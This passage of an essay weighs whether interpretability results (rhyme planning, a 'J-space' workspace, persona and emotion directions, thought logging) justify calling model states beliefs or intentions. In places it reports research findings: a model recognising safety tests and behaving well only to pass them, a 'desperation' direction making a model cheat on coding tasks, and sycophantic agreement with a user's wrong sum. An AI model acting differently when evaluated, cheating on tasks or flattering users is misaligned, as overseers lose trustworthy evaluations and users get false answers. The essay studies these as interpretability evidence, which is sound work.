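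They call this planning, although the graph contains only nodes for sounds and words. Someone who plans to end on a certain word also chooses the earlier words to lead up to it. So if the model is planning, changing the plan should change the middle of the line, whereas a mere label for the rabbit features would predict nothing beyond the last word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a case like this in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers swapped its representation of "fight" for that of "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

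The state forms in advance, serves a goal and guides the steps towards it, so it plays much of the role that an intention has in folk psychology. This gives limited support to vindicating the mental word. Friedman and Duede discuss a paper in which Williams compares such features with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention and finds that they meet some of its conditions but not all. For Bratman, an intention also has to fit with the agent's other intentions and resist reconsideration, and a rhyme that matters for one line has little chance to do either.

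Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan, so the result does not reduce planning to these features either.

### How far the science has got

Half is a good rate for this field, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe their examples as proofs that certain mechanisms exist and warn that the sample is biased towards what their tools can detect.

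More than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere were similarly modest in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. They concluded that the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvement before they could deliver many of the expected benefits.

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post explaining the change, describes even near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach", though it doesn't rule out success with more time and investment. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. It had predicted that a probe built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an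 ordinary probe, but this was largely false.

The team now prefers problems where it can measure whether a method has helped. Its main example is from Anthropic, whose safety tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8 per cent of cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods.

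This success is awkward for an eliminativist. The researchers had no detailed account of how the model recognises a test, but they found a single direction, gave it a mental name, and used it to predict and change the model's behaviour.

Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind team and helped to found the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Some readers of the team's post disagreed about what the change meant. One said he had doubted the approach for years and thought the outcome was foreseeable. Another objected to choosing research by its expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. If the second reader is right, the team's retreat reflects its priorities as well as the difficulty of the problem, and someone else might still succeed.

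*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. If so, eliminativists will never get the mechanistic replacement for mental vocabulary that they expect.

### Words a model is ready to say

The July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues makes the boldest use of mental vocabulary so far. It starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" where many of these processes can use it. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and hold it in mind. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same functions in language models, and took no position on whether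 a model has experiences.

They built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a tiny change in the residual stream affects what the model will say, now or later:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J estimates the final state it tends to lead to, and the model's ordinary output step converts that estimate into a ranked list of tokens. Averaging picks out what a state disposes the model to output in general and filters out effects specific to one text.

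This picks out a part of the activations that the researchers call the J-space. It typically contains about 25 active directions at a time and never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. The lens showed 21 in the middle layers, then 42, and 49 only near the end. Researchers could use the lens to look for 56 in an assistant that is about to agree with 54. Failing to find it would prove little, though, because Gurnee and colleagues had less success changing answers through the J-space with number words than with countries.

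To show that the model uses these states, the researchers swapped one for another. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

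Another experiment bears more directly on belief. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
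| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, it is hard to say what the model believes about the passage. Its reports and inferences fit the belief that the passage is in French, but it continues writing in Spanish. Lewis's test requires one state to fill the whole role of a belief, and here different states fill different parts of it. "The model knows that the passage is in Spanish" covers at least two kinds of information: information the model can report and reason with, and information that only guides its writing.

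This is kind dissolution. The concept of memory was split in a similar way after studies of the patient H.M., who learned to trace a star without remembering that he had ever done it. As with memory, everyday language already marks some of the difference. A native speaker can use the subjunctive correctly without being able to say what it is, and people readily describe this as knowing how to do something without thinking about it. So the experiment is a reason to split "knows", but it also gives some support to the ordinary idea of having something in mind.

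### What the word "workspace" adds

A theory of the workspace should predict which abilities a model loses without one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers slightly overstates the result when it says that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", because accuracy fell much less on school maths problems when the model could write out its working.

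The theory also suggested a new way to train models. If a model's silent reasoning uses the same states as its speech, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if it says nothing. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the newly trained states from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

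Nobody would have thought of this experiment by looking at a direction with an arbitrary label. But one can state the prediction without mental words, by saying that the states that influence later output also influence intermediate computation. An eliminativist could keep the prediction and treat "workspace" as a temporary aid for arriving at it.

Nanda is one of the outside experts whose responses Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). He reproduced the paper's core findings on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and thinks the evidence for some such space is overwhelming. He has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the paper's claims. He prefers to call it a "cognitive space" that serves as "working memory". These terms are more cautious than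 "global workspace", but both come from psychology.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but also list differences from the brain. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, while the J-space has about 25 active directions, although later analysis suggested that these amount to perhaps six coherent ideas. The brain probably has neurons specialised for the workspace, whereas a model uses the same units for everything. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which are largely absent from a language model.

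Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a more basic doubt in the same commentary. The experiments show that a model has some states it can report and use flexibly, but these may not belong to one system. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, through unrelated mechanisms. The wide effects of J-space directions are also less surprising than they seem, because the lens picks out directions that affect the output. If the doubt is justified, researchers will have to split the category "workspace" too.

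### Emotions and character traits

Researchers have also given everyday names to directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and co-authors began with the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. They prompted a model to display the trait and then to avoid it, averaged its activations over each set of replies, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. Adding the sycophancy direction to the model's activations made it more sycophantic.

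So far, "sycophancy" is only a label for the direction. The researchers built the direction from sycophantic replies, so it isn't surprising that it produces more of them. They also used it to predict, before training, which texts would make a model more sycophantic, but that prediction comes from measuring the direction and would be just as good if the direction had a different name. The name may also be too broad, since a single direction could easily hide the difference between giving way to a user's opinion and giving way when asked "Are you sure?".

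Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) that Claude has directions in its activations for emotions such as desperation, and that strengthening the desperation direction made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks. Labeling that direction "desperation" would let anyone who knows that desperate people cut corners predict this result, while labeling it with a number would not.

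The model may be representing a desperate character without feeling desperate itself. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they removed part of the J-space. The model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The part they removed seems to support writing about experience in general.

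### Tools that answer in English

An eliminativist can object that these methods were almost certain to produce familiar words, even if those words match nothing real in the model. The Jacobian lens returns tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can't reveal a concept that has no token. People name features by reading examples of the text that activates them.

This is partly right, and it limits what the findings show. Most of the variance in a model's activations lies outside the J-space, where the features mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping. Researchers already need words unrelated to belief or desire to describe that part of the model.

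But the objection doesn't explain why the interventions work. If "spider" were the wrong name for the state that Gurnee and colleagues changed, replacing that state with the one for "ant" would be unlikely to make the model give the number of legs on an ant. By contrast, an alchemist who tried to move the "spirit of mercury" from one metal to another would not have gotten the predicted result.

Researchers can also discover that they started with the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede mention a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Simple probes had trouble reading the board from the network's activations when researchers labelled each piece as black or white, but did much better when each piece was labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. The probes showed that the network divided up the pieces by whose turn it was rather than by colour, although the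 better labels were also ordinary ones.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to deliberately aim for mental descriptions. He argues that finding the concepts active in a system is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He thinks researchers also need to identify the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it.

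He therefore proposes a project called thought logging, in which researchers would build a tool that records the most relevant propositional attitudes of an AI system over time. For the assistant that agrees with the user, such a log might read:

- believes that 7 × 8 = 56
- believes that the user thinks 7 × 8 = 54
- wants the user to approve of its answer
- intends to say that 7 × 8 = 54

The bystander could use the log to check whether she was right, but current tools don't produce anything like it. If the Jacobian lens showed "56", "wrong" and "agree" just before the assistant answered, these words would be consistent with the log above, but also with a model that thinks the user is wrong to expect 56 and is about to agree with itself. The lens detects concepts, but not how they combine into propositions or what attitude the model takes to those propositions.

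Chalmers compares his project to a problem that David Lewis set in 1974: given every physical fact about a man called Karl, work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had posed a version a year earlier in which the only evidence was a person's behaviour. Nobody has had such complete information about a person, but interpretability researchers have it about language models and still don't know how to derive a list of beliefs from it.

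Chalmers concedes to the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to refine or replace them. He would also accept states quite unlike ordinary beliefs, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate without resembling a sentence. But he argues for keeping attitudes of some kind, because to judge whether a system is dangerous, people have to know what it is aiming at and what it takes the world to be like.

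This is a good reason to look for attitudes, but it isn't evidence that they exist, just as people's need to know what the gods intended wasn't evidence that there were gods. Chalmers's argument counts against elimination only if thought logging makes progress. He describes thought logging as a long-term project on which researchers should be able to make at least partial progress.

### Belief or acceptance

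Friedman and Duede think researchers are looking for attitudes in the wrong way. They say the usual method is to choose some internal state, list the features a belief should have, and conclude that the state is a belief if it has them. They apply this criticism to Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief.

Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from Bratman. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, but doubt it at home. An acceptance can guide action, fit with other acceptances and concern any subject, so it could meet most of a researcher's criteria for belief. But acceptances depend on what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to the next.

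A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't distinguish believing a sentence from merely accepting it. It may not even be detecting truth, since the label "widely believed by experts" would sort most of its training sentences the same way. In the multiplication example, the assistant might believe that 7 × 8 is 54 for the length of the conversation, or merely accept the user's figure to get on with the task. One test is to tell the assistant that a builder will use the answer to order materials. If it then goes back to 56, it had probably only accepted 54.

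Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour, testing a model across many settings with different evidence and stakes, and use mechanistic tools as part of that work. They are following an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience. They also suspect that perfect access to a model's activations may be neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering what it wants.

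They are right that no single probe result can establish a belief. The objection is weaker against mechanistic research as a whole, because a researcher can apply the same probe in each of their settings. Suppose the truth score for "7 × 8 = 54" stayed low whatever the stakes, while the assistant's answer changed with them. The behaviour would suggest that the assistant only accepted 54, and the probe would help to rule out the alternative that it changed its mind each time.

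### Grammar as a parallel case

The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defend the real-patterns view in a debate about grammar. They argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that linguistics can learn from language models. In their 2026 reply to critics, they say that grammatical structures are real in Dennett's sense. In their view, a linguist's theory explains how people and models use language even if neither contains a circuit that matches it.

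Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that this reverses Dennett's example. In the Game of Life, a simple rule produces complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a simple theory to describe a messy mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald answer that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. They say that probably nothing in the head corresponds consistently to a belief, yet the concept is useful for prediction.

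Raphaël Millière accepts the real-patterns view but thinks Futrell and Mahowald underestimate mechanistic research. He thinks it can show which algorithm a model has learned, as well as confirm that the model behaves as a theory says. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect less definite answers. They argue that brains and large networks both compute many things only approximately, so searching either one for a circuit that carries out a grammatical rule exactly will fail. They also warn that an interpretability method that is flexible enough can find structure that isn't there.

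The rhyming couplet example supports Millière's view. A couplet looks much the same whether the model chose "rabbit" at the start of the line or at the end, so reading it would not show whether the model had planned. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but after examining its internals they concluded that it had planned. The mechanistic evidence helped them choose between two descriptions, both in ordinary words. This is also a problem for anyone who says that behaviour must always come first.

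Futrell and Mahowald's caution still applies to belief. The claim that a model plans its rhymes concerned one kind of task, and even there the evidence covered only half of the poems. The claim that a model believes 7 × 8 = 56 concerns its behaviour across several tasks, such as solving homework problems, calculating floor areas and arguing with users. The more situations a mental term covers, the less likely researchers are to find a single mechanism behind it, and the more its defenders will have to rely on the pattern in behaviour.

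### New terms in place of old ones

Some authors want new words. In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested "belief\*" for a state that does much of what a belief does, so that people can discuss such states in machines without deciding whether the machines are conscious. Chalmers's "generalized propositional attitudes" have a similar purpose. Both terms revise folk psychology, because they keep most of what "belief" implies but not all of it.

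John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim go further in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that models and people divide up the world differently, so people will need new words both for what models represent and for what people want from them. They taught models one new word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied. This comes closer to what Paul Churchland hoped for, since new words can refer to whatever a model turns out to contain. But neither word replaces a mental term, and people would use both alongside "knows" and "wants".

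"J-space" is a better test because it could replace an ordinary phrase, "has in mind". An engineer who found 56 in the J-space of the assistant that agrees with 54 could be more precise than the bystander who says "it knows better". The engineer could say that the right answer is probably available for the assistant to report and reason with, and that removing it should affect some tasks but not others. If the engineer found 54 there and no trace of 56, the bystander would have some reason to withdraw her explanation.
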